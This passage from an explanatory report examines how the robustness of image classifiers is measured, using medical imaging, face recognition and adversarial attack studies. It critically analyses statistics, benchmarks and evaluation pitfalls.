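Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest from results like these that there may be little practical need for training aimed at random noise, because training against attacks already provides the benefit. But the benchmark counts only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Multiplying its score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly both with and without noise. With the weaker noise, this share is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. With the stronger noise, the shares are 44.6% and 79.5%. The better choice for a clinic therefore depends on how noisy its images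 are.

A tester who doesn't know the noise distribution can look for the worst one in a plausible set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, trained a small program to generate the random noise that most often misleads a classifier. They tested a photograph classifier with changes of up to 16 grey levels per pixel, counting only photographs it classified correctly without added noise. It remained correct for 97.2% of uniform noise and 76.3% of the noise from the trained program, while a strong attack made it misclassify every image. This order follows from the definitions, because the worst distribution in a set can't give a higher score than any other member. If the set includes distributions that always produce one chosen change, the measure becomes worst-case robustness.

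The figure that Wang and colleagues present as a conservative estimate is conservative only if the search finds the worst distribution. Noise that adapts to each image can do everything that fixed noise can, so its minimum score can't be higher. Yet in one comparison, the lowest score the search found was 84.2% with adaptive noise and 73.3% with fixed noise. At least the adaptive search therefore stopped well above the minimum, so such figures are best read as upper estimates of the worst score.

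### Blurred tissue images

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied the measure to PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine categories. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, and held back 7,180 images for testing. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean test images correctly. They then applied six corruptions, and these are the probabilistic robustness figures for four of them:

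| Network | Defocus | Motion blur | Saturation | Brightness, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.03% | 40.20% | 77.03% | 62.84% and 76.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.32% | 40.74% | 76.89% | 67.91% and 77.03% |

Blur did much more damage than changes in colour, and motion blur did the most. A laboratory can use this ordering to decide which defect to eliminate first. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao also observe that ResNet-50, which was more accurate on clean images, wasn't consistently more robust. It trailed by 0.14 percentage points on saturation, a gap that chance alone could produce with 7,180 images, but was clearly ahead on defocus and on one of the brightness changes.

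This is a very small study, with one dataset, two networks of the same family and six corruptions. The paper gives no confidence intervals and does not state how severe each corruption was or how many random versions of each image the networks were given. The missing severities matter most, because a slight blur and a heavy one would give very different results. Without them, readers cannot tell whether 40.20% reflects ordinary problems in a pathology laboratory or a broken scanner.

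The denominator is uncertain too. The study says it follows the *PRBench* protocol, which counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean. If it did so here, 66.03% is the accuracy on those images alone, and the accuracy on all defocused images would lie between 59.9% and 69.2%, depending on how many of the images misclassified when clean were classified correctly when defocused.

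### What a run without failures supports

Some failures are rare enough that a test finds none. Suppose a classifier fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests. The probability that it passes them all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance, as the derivation in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows:

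$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n randomly sampled tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The limit is about 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure and 0.01% after 30,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial reveals no cases of a particular side effect. They also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This subgroup calculation is easy to forget in image testing. If only 150 of 3,000 tests involved children and no test failed, the upper limit on the failure rate for children is 2%.

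The rule suits only rare events. A network that misclassifies one in eleven clean images, as ResNet-18 did on PathMNIST, will not pass 3,000 tests in a row. A run that long is plausible if "failure" means only that mild compression changed the label, or that a face matcher accepted a stranger. The rule is well established in biometrics. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2019) lists it for both false acceptances and false rejections. The 2006 edition of the international standard for biometric testing (BSI, 2006) lists it under a heading that limits it to independent, identically distributed comparisons.

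### Ten copies of one patient

Robustness tests easily violate that condition. Suppose a developer takes X-rays of 300 patients, makes ten blurred copies of each and finds no errors in the 3,000 results. The rule with $n$ = 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1%.

Now suppose that for 0.9% of patients the classifier fails on every blurred copy, perhaps because their lesions are faint, and that for everyone else it never fails. The true failure rate is 0.9%, nine times the limit. The developer would still have a fair chance of seeing no failure, because a sample of 300 patients contains none of these people with probability

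$$0.991^{300}\approx 6.6\%$$

With 3,000 different patients, that probability would be about two in a trillion. The nine extra copies of each patient's image don't make the sample any more likely to include a patient with a faint lesion. For a claim about future patients, the safe value of $n$ is therefore 300, the number of patients, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

If copies of the same image failed independently of each other, 3,000 would be the right number. Most classifiers are presumably somewhere in between, but a test without failures can't show where, because it has no failures to check for clustering. Failures clearly cluster in the *PRBench* results. With the weaker noise, the ordinary network failed on 2.4% of noisy copies overall. About 90% of images had a failure rate of at most 1%, so the remaining 10% must have had an average failure rate above 14%.

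Patients can also be correlated. If all 300 had their X-rays taken on the same machine, the test covers only that machine, regardless of the number of patients.

Face matching has a more extreme version of this problem because testers can compare everyone with everyone. With five photographs each of 50 people, there are 30,625 ways to pair photographs of different people. A run without a false match would suggest an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the false match rate. But using each person only once would leave 25 independent pairs and a limit of 11%. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated a dataset of this size and two matching algorithms with equal true error rates. Three of the six methods they tried for calculating intervals, including the usual one that treats all comparisons as independent, could lead a tester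 to conclude that one algorithm was worse. Fogliato and colleagues recommend an interval that corrects for people who appear in several comparisons, the only one that remained reliable when error rates were low and comparisons overlapped.

Engineers who assess safety software have the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". They instead state how much they doubt the assumption and calculate the most conservative bound consistent with that doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that the effect can be negligible in some cases. It also reports that, surprisingly, a run with no failures can justify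 less confidence than a run with a few when independence is in doubt. A possible explanation is that tests that kept repeating the same easy case would also produce no failures.

### Weighting tests by expected use

Even with thousands of independent patients, a laboratory measures the error rate for the mix of images it chose. Reliability engineers correct for this with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. Software engineers have used the idea since at least the early 1990s. For a classifier, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into small regions and combine the regions' error rates:

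$$\text{overall error}=\sum_i w_i\,e_i$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in region $i$ and $e_i$ is the error rate there.

Conditions such as "clean" and "defocused" can take the place of regions. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that two pathology laboratories both use the ResNet-18 from the PathMNIST study, and treat its robustness figures as accuracies:

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of images, laboratory A | Share of images, laboratory B |
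|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.68% | 90% | 80% |
| Defocused | 66.03% | 7% | 14% |
| Motion-blurred | 40.20% | 3% | 6% |
| **Overall error** | | **12.6%** | **15.8%** |

For laboratory A, the clean images contribute 8.4 percentage points of error, the defocused ones 2.4 and the motion-blurred ones 1.8. A tenth of the images therefore causes a third of the mistakes. Laboratory B uses the same network and would make about 32 more mistakes per 1,000 images. Nothing in Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao's results could have predicted either total, because the shares in the last two columns are facts about the laboratories and not about the network. (If the study left out images that were wrong when clean, the totals become 12.2% to 13.1% for A and 15.0% to 16.9% for B.)

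In an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues found an average error of 10.7% when they counted every region equally and 3.7% when they weighted regions by the estimated profile. On a set of small photographs, the two figures were almost the same, 23.8% and 23.4%. In both cases they examined only the most frequent regions, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

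The profile can also guide the search for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who ignore it are likely to spend their budget on failures that users will rarely meet. They propose looking for the misleading inputs most likely to occur in operation. For the two laboratories, that means testing moderate defocus thoroughly before trying unusual distortions.

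### When the profile shifts

Operational profiles change over time as staff change, lenses get dirty, or a hospital starts to receive slides from a second site. An error rate calculated for last year's mix may therefore no longer be accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often don't know the future profile, which is one reason developers collect balanced training data.

This is a valid argument against quoting a single overall error rate. It is weaker if the developer publishes the error rate for each condition, because each laboratory can then calculate an overall rate from its own share of images in each condition, and recalculate when those shares change, without retesting the network. With the figures above, each percentage point of images that shifts from clean to motion-blurred adds about half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

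Measuring the shares is also much cheaper than measuring accuracy, because a technician can see that an image is blurred without knowing the diagnosis. The sample must still be large enough to give a precise estimate. If 6 of 200 images are motion-blurred, the estimated share is 3%, but the true share could be from about 1% to 6%, which leaves an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the overall error. With the same estimate from 2,000 images, the range narrows to roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. For systems already in use, Zhao and colleagues suggest continuously updating the profile from incoming unlabelled data and adding a detector for sudden changes.

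A laboratory that can't predict its profile can set limits on it instead. If defocus never affects more than 14% of images and motion blur never more than 6%, this network's error is at most 15.8%. This applies the idea of Wang and colleagues to conditions instead of pixels. Here too the bound depends entirely on the limits, because without them the worst profile consists only of motion-blurred images and the error is 59.8%.

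Recalculation fails when the error rates within the conditions change. The 66.03% for defocus holds only at the severity the study used, and it falls if a lens drifts further out of focus, even when the share of defocused images stays the same. The laboratory test also blurred every kind of tissue equally. If a slide scanner loses focus mainly on thick or folded tissue, its blurred images may be harder to classify for reasons other than blur. The table also has no condition for images that are both defocused and overexposed. A laboratory that buys a new scanner can recount its blurred images within a day, but it also needs correctly diagnosed images from that scanner before it can calculate an error rate.

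## Benchmarks of artificially corrupted images

A pathology laboratory can test how a classifier handles blur by using software to blur images of old slides. Pathologists have already diagnosed these slides, so the correct answers are known. A corruption benchmark does this for a list of defects at fixed strengths, so different research groups can test their models on identical images.

### From damaged images to a score

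Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, and it became the model for later benchmarks. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to the ImageNet test photographs. Each type has five severity levels, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) applied the method to medical images in *MedMNIST-C*. Each severity level is a fixed software setting. In their example, brightening has an intensity of 1.1 at level 1 and 1.9 at level 5.

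Both benchmarks score a network against AlexNet, an early image classifier that serves as a common yardstick. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the mistakes that the corruption added:

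$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

The final score is the average over all corruptions. A score of 100% means "as bad as AlexNet", and lower is better.

MedMNIST-C contains 12 datasets from 9 imaging modalities (ways of taking medical images). All 12 get JPEG compression and pixelation. Di Salvo and colleagues chose the other corruptions from the literature on each modality, for example:

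| Images | Some of the corruptions |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | Defocus, motion blur, stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans | Four kinds of noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes |
| Skin lesions seen through a dermatoscope | Black corners from the instrument, characters from the camera display |
| Retina photographs | Darkening, loss of contrast, noise, defocus |
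| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, loss of contrast |

They then trained five networks on every dataset. The accuracies below are balanced, so each disease category counts equally, however rare it is.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148% |
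| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60% |

The vision transformer's performance dropped by far the least. ResNet50 was the least robust, contrary to the results on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that training set size plays a role.

VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its relative error of 114% looks like a larger loss, and the paper describes its drop as severe. The discrepancy must come from averaging ratios. Suppose AlexNet loses 1 point under compression and 20 under blur, while another network loses 3 and 12. The other network loses less on average (7.5 points against 10.5), but its ratios are 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. Corruptions that barely affect AlexNet therefore get most of the weight.

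Measuring each network against its own clean performance avoids the comparison with AlexNet but can make weak models look robust. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven of the same datasets, with only 50 images per category, and tested them under five corruptions at three severities. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, a network called ABMIL scored 0.219 on clean images and 0.217 on corrupted ones, keeping 99% of its performance. Their own ZACH-ViT fell from 0.304 to 0.255, keeping 84%, but still scored higher than ABMIL on corrupted scans. Random guessing among four equally common categories would score about 0.25, so ABMIL lost little because it was already doing no better than chance on clean images. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero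 also warn about low baselines, which are a good reason to distrust any robustness figure reported without clean accuracy.

### Forty-four versions of 640 wrist X-rays

A general benchmark can rank network designs, but a hospital wants to know how well one model makes one diagnosis. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a model that looks for breaks in the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. In earlier work they had noticed that ordinary file processing added noise too faint to see, which could mislead the model. They tested it on 640 clean X-rays from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, 46% of them with fractures, and on 43 altered versions of the set.

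Accuracy on the clean images was 92.0%. Several of the stronger corruptions lowered it to about 77%, but the published precision and recall show that they did so in opposite ways:

| Version | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345 normal wrists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2.0 | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
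| Grey noise, standard deviation 6 | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

After blurring, the model still finds nearly every fracture but also flags about a third of the normal wrists. After contrast enhancement, it misses almost half the fractures. The enhancement filter makes X-rays easier for people to read and is built into some viewing software. An emergency department could handle the false alarms on blurred images by sending more patients for a second look, but it has no such remedy for fractures that the model never flags. The accuracy column does not show this difference.

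Corruption benchmarks are best at isolating the cause of errors. Every version shows the same 640 wrists, so only the blur can have caused the 100 extra false alarms. A comparison between two hospitals never isolates a cause this clearly. The benchmark is also quick to run. Its 44 versions contain 56,320 images, which the model can process in under eight minutes at the 6 to 8 milliseconds per image that Lin and colleagues measured on a consumer graphics card.

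Controlled changes also help to explain a weakness. Grey noise, which is identical in the three colour channels the network expects, hurt accuracy more than coloured noise, which differs between them. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the network was trained on greyscale images. Averaging alone may explain it, because part of the noise cancels if the network combines three channels with independent noise. Averaging would reduce coloured noise with a standard deviation of 4 to about 2.3, and the model's accuracy under that coloured noise (88.9%) is close to its accuracy under grey noise of 2 (89.1%). Since X-rays have no colour, the results for grey noise are the ones that matter to a hospital.

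Severity levels have no common unit, so it is hard to compare a model's robustness to noise with its robustness to blur. Lin and colleagues measured how far the pixels of each version had moved from the originals. Blur with σ = 1.0 and grey noise of 2 changed the pixels by nearly the same amount, but accuracy was 84.2% with the blur and 89.1% with the noise, presumably because blur removes the thin edges that reveal a fracture. After pooling most versions, they found a strong linear relationship between image quality and accuracy. However, they left out the contrast-enhanced images, and the mildest of those had poor quality scores but 88.8% accuracy. A quality score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can classify a particular image correctly. Without radiologists' readings of the same blurred X-rays, nobody can tell how much of the lost accuracy is due to the model's limitations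 and how much is due to blur removing information that any reader would need.

According to the study's text, hospitals could compress images by up to 70% and keep 90% accuracy, but accuracy at that setting is 86.1% in the results table, which is 38 more mistakes in 640 images than on the clean set. The study also tested the effect of screenshots, which doctors sometimes use when they can't get the original file. Shrinking the X-rays to a width of 600 pixels with software, to simulate screenshots, lowered accuracy to 81.7%, while real screenshots of the same width, taken in the program ImageJ, lowered it to 78.1%.

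### Which face model is the most robust?

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the equivalent for face recognition, *OODFace*. They applied 20 corruptions at five severities to three public collections of face photographs and tested 19 models. The main results are for Labeled Faces in the Wild, where a model must decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person.

Across the 19 models in Kang and colleagues' table, accuracy on clean photographs was some guide to accuracy on corrupted ones, with a correlation of about 0.77. But it didn't separate the best models, which are the ones a buyer would shortlist. Four of them (AdaFace, ElasticFace, TopoFR and TransFace) scored between 99.75% and 99.83% on clean pairs, while their average on corrupted pairs ranged from 92.5% to 95.2%. FaceNet, which dates from 2015, made more than three times as many mistakes as TopoFR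 on clean pairs and matched it on corrupted ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that the two accuracies have little to do with each other, which is right for the best models but not for all 19.

The apparent size of the loss also depends on the measure. TopoFR lost 7.3% of its clean accuracy, but its error rate rose 34-fold, from 0.22% to 7.51%.

A ranking needs an average, and the average needs a list of corruptions. ArcFace and TopoFR show how much depends on that list:

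| Corruptions in the average | ArcFace | TopoFR |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 95.16% | 92.49% |
| All 20, with the five types of random noise counted as one | 95.66% | 95.19% |
| The 15 without random noise | 95.83% | 96.09% |
| Brightness, colour shift and JPEG compression only | 99.14% | 99.49% |

ArcFace scores higher than TopoFR over the full list because it withstands random noise far better. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, ArcFace scored 88.9% and TopoFR 70.7%. But the list includes five kinds of random noise and only one kind of brightness change. If the five are counted as one, most of ArcFace's lead disappears, and if they are left out, TopoFR leads.

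Both rankings are valid. An equal-weight average corresponds to an operational profile in which one photograph in four has heavy digital noise and one in twenty has frost on the lens, with a fifth of each at the worst severity. No border gate works under those conditions. The last row is probably more representative of an indoor gate with a good camera, while an operator of night-time surveillance cameras might care mostly about noise. Kang and colleagues publish the results for each corruption separately, so each operator can calculate an average that fits their own conditions, which is far more useful than the official one.

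The benchmark is too small to measure how often impostors would get past the border agency's checks. Even if all 6,000 pairs showed different people and a model accepted none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false match rate would be about one in 2,000. Agencies set thresholds for rates hundreds of times lower.

Some accuracy losses on synthetic images may also come from the editing tool rather than the intended change. Kang and colleagues edited faces to alter their age, expression and head pose. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all eight of these edits, from closed eyes to older skin to a turned head, but over 99% on added glasses and make-up, for which they used other software. They attribute the losses to gaps in the models' training data, but such different edits are unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly the same amount by coincidence. More likely, the editing method slightly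 alters everyone's identity whatever the intended change, and this lowers the models' scores.

### Counting refused photographs

Kang and colleagues also sent the corrupted photographs to three commercial services, which often replied that they had found no face. The rejection rate then decides what "accuracy" means. These are averages over the 20 corruptions:

| Service | Refused | Correct, of accepted inputs | Correct, of all inputs |
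|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 35.3% | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| iFLYTEK | 25.7% | 93.8% | 69.7% |
| Tencent | 19.9% | 98.2% | 78.6% |

Aliyun performs best of the three on accepted inputs but worst when all inputs are counted. The middle column pools all the accepted inputs and differs from the published averages. The paper gives Aliyun an average of 94.47%, but that figure includes the clean photographs and counts salt-and-pepper noise as zero, even though Aliyun refused every such input and its accuracy there is undefined. The published averages therefore rank Tencent, rather than Aliyun, as the most accurate on accepted inputs.

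Kang and colleagues call the refusals catastrophic failures, which seems too harsh for some uses. "Correct, of all inputs" counts a refused impostor as a mistake, even though a gate should refuse impostors. An honest traveller who is refused loses a few minutes at a staffed desk. But for someone unlocking a flat on a snowy night, with no staff to help, a refusal is about as bad as a wrong answer. In either case, a buyer needs both columns and the rejection rate, because a vendor can raise accuracy on accepted inputs by refusing more inputs.

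Refusing bad images only helps if the quality check detects the defects. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested how 16 vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, grade medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average grade by 20.6%, but changes in brightness lowered it by only 0.8%, and some models graded corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. Telling the models that an image came from a world-class institution raised the grade by 17%. A hospital using such a model as a filter would pass many badly exposed images to the classifier. These models had no specific training for the task, so a purpose-built check might do much better.

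### Degraded faces and forensic comparisons

Police photographs are often dark, blurred and taken from the side at once, so we can't tell from real cases which defect causes errors. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, used computer-generated faces to vary one defect at a time. They drew a database of 167 faces, roughly representative of the United States population, from a pool of 50,000. They searched it with 167 degraded faces, of which 83 had a counterpart in the database, and repeated the experiment 256 times. The matcher was an open-source version of ArcFace, set to the threshold its developers recommend.

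Missed matches increased as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer with degradation. Cuellar and colleagues explain that degradation lowers the similarity between any two faces, including those of strangers. They add that investigators are least likely to doubt a match when the photograph is good. The false-match result seems to conflict with Grother's demonstration that an algorithm can rate tiny images of different people as similar. One possible reason is that Cuellar and colleagues degraded only the search photograph and left the database images sharp.

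Errors were more frequent for women and for Black people, and most frequent for Black women. This agrees with earlier research on real photographs, but the experiment can't establish it independently because one program generated the faces and another assigned their race and sex. The generator's pose editor changed faces slightly even at zero rotation, so the researchers shifted the pose curve to compensate. Unlike the commercial services, they made the matcher compare images even when it had found no face in them, so they regard their results as a lower bound on the performance of a working system.

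Their most quotable conclusion is that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions and for the worst-affected groups. They support it with these error rates:

| Method | False positives per million | False negatives per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 1 | 6 |
| Fingerprints | 1,000 | 750 |
| Firearms | 10,100 | 37 |

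The face recognition figures come from a NIST test with high-quality images, as Cuellar and colleagues note, so they don't show how well face recognition works in the worst conditions. They are also rates for comparing two photographs. At one false positive per million comparisons, the formula for database searches gives a false match in about 63% of searches when the database holds a million faces and the person isn't among them. With 167 faces, it gives about 0.02%. Some police tools search billions of images. The conclusion is reasonable for comparing two good photographs, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it holds for a blurred photograph of a suspect and a large database.

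### Thresholds and training fitted to the test

Cuellar and colleagues fixed their threshold before the test. For the commercial services, Kang and colleagues instead chose the best threshold for each dataset within the vendors' ranges. Adjusting the threshold this way can hide the harm a corruption does. In the invented example used earlier, the same-person pairs scored 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.30, and the different-person pairs scored 0.71, 0.44, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.47, the matcher classifies eight of the ten pairs correctly. If blur lowers every score by 0.20, it classifies only six correctly, because two more same-person pairs fall below the threshold. A tester who lowers the threshold to 0.27 gets eight correct again and can report that blur did no harm.

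A gate can't reset its threshold for each blurred traveller, but a clinic could reset it once for a new scanner. This is sensible if the clinic sets the threshold on one group of patients and measures the result on another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same group for both in *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*. Their model uses photographs of a patient's tongue and face to detect narrowed heart arteries. They tested it on 200 people from another hospital site, then picked a new threshold for each subgroup of those people and reported the improvement on the same data. For the 106 people with high blood pressure, specificity rose from 82.1% to 87.2% and sensitivity fell from 82.1% to 79.1%, which means two fewer false alarms and two more missed patients. The paper presents this as evidence that adjusting thresholds can optimise performance across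 patient groups, but a difference of four people could easily vanish or reverse in the next 200.

Developers can fit the model, as well as the threshold, to the test. Di Salvo and colleagues tried to make a network more robust by training it on their own corruptions and, unusually, measured the gain in two ways. When the network was trained on the same corruptions it was tested on, its average AUC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 percentage points, from 84.1%. When they held back a whole family of corruptions (all kinds of blur, for example) from training and tested only on that family, the gain was 4.0 points. RandAugment, which applies random changes to training images without using any medical knowledge, gave a gain of 3.9 points.

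More than half of the benefit therefore depended on knowing the test in advance. On some datasets nearly all of it did. For microscope images of kidney cells, for example, the gain shrank from 9.3 points to 0.9. Di Salvo and colleagues concede that the larger figure might seem an overestimate, but they see it as proof that medical knowledge is valuable in training. A laboratory that knows its scanner loses focus should train on defocused slides, and for that laboratory the larger gain is the relevant one. For a defect that nobody foresaw, the smaller gain is the better guide, and on this evidence the medically tailored corruptions were hardly better than generic ones.

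The problem will grow as benchmarks age. Kang and colleagues recommend training future face models on their corrupted photographs. Models trained this way will do well on OODFace, but a buyer won't be able to tell from the score whether a model has become robust or was merely trained on the test material. Repairing photographs with restoration software before matching them isn't an easy solution either, because in Kang and colleagues' experiments it raised accuracy for some corruptions, mainly noise, and lowered it for others.

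### Mild tests that the developer chose

Public benchmarks at least set the same severities for everyone, whereas developers who write their own test can choose changes that their model is likely to handle well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that the coronary model was strongly robust to brightness and contrast changes of up to 20% and to light noise. The AUC was 0.896 on the original photographs, 0.893 with altered brightness and 0.900 with altered contrast.

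A brightness change of 20% is near the bottom of the 10% to 90% range that Di Salvo and colleagues use as an example. The test did not include blur, compression or a different camera. Staff at both sites photographed every patient with the same type of device, in a sealed box with a controlled lamp and a chin rest, and retook blurred pictures. The noise result cannot be checked, because the table shows 0.830 in every column of that row, including the one for the change in AUC. It would have been the most interesting of the three results because, if the stated noise level refers to a scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 5 grey levels, and grey noise of that strength lowered the wrist model's performance by 10 percentage points.

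The lamp in the box varies by up to 10%, so even a small change of 20% covers more than the device should ever produce, and the test is decent evidence that such variation does little harm to the AUC in that box. But Zhao and colleagues propose the model for community clinics and home health monitoring, where people would presumably use whatever camera and light they have, and the test provides no evidence about how the model would perform under those conditions.

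Raising the severity until the model fails is a fairer design, since the developer no longer decides where the test stops. Lin and colleagues did this with blur. The wrist model's accuracy was 90.3% at σ = 0.5, 84.2% at 1.0 and 72.0% at 3.0. If they had stopped at 0.5, they could have called the model robust to blur. With the full range of results, a hospital can decide how much accuracy it would accept losing and check whether its own X-rays are less blurred than the level that causes that loss.

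## Tests with deliberate attacks

In an adversarial test, a program searches for a change to a given image that makes a given classifier fail. Corruption benchmarks instead apply changes from a fixed list, and sampling draws changes at random. The search can expose failures too rare for random sampling to find.

### What the tester has to specify

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) asks testers to begin with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because the classifier's developer can always reply that the claim didn't cover the attack that succeeded.

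Some attackers want any wrong answer, and others want a specific one. A person on a watchlist only needs the system to miss them, while someone using a stolen passport has to match its owner's face.

A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and see the scores or labels the network returns, or practise on a similar network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend white-box tests, because a design seldom stays secret and a network that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one.

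The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. Testers usually choose a pixelwise ball, the same set that verifiers use in proofs. Some limit is necessary, since an unrestricted attacker could swap in another patient's X-ray. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that real attackers don't respect such limits, but argue that a network that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

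The last choice is the search procedure. In the most common one, the program calculates how the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that makes an error more likely, brings the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right afterwards.

A search can miss a failure. The two-pixel network used earlier to explain verifiers labels an image as diseased as long as its pixels differ by less than 0.3. Both pixels start at 0.5 and can each change by up to 0.2, so changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 flips the label. But when the pixels are equal, both of the network's units are exactly at the point where they switch on, and standard software treats the slope there as zero. A search that starts from the original image therefore never moves, and the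 tester records the network as robust. If the search starts from 0.52 and 0.48 instead, it finds the failure.

A failed attack shows only that this search found nothing, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. Signs of a broken search include attacks that succeed less often with a larger budget, a classifier that does not fail under an unlimited budget, and random noise that causes failures the search missed. Testers who run several attacks should combine the results image by image. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image.

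### Defences that passed and later fell

In 2018, many defences passed their developers' tests because they had disabled the search for harmful images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven hid the slopes that the search uses. Some added a processing step that has no slope, some added randomness, and others used such long chains of calculation that the slopes vanished or became enormous. The harmful images still existed. Searches designed for each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%.

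Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, withstood the new attacks best. It was still 47% accurate on small photographs with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, and the results were consistent with its developers' claims.

An adaptive attack is a search designed around a particular defence, and researchers soon came to expect one in every evaluation. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by 2025.

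One recent defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere", makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the verdicts of different layers of the network. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning and that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of the main public leaderboard. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeated that test and then adapted the search step by step:

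| Search | Small photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| One standard attack, run for longer | 54.0% |
| The same, prepared on a simplified copy of the defence | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

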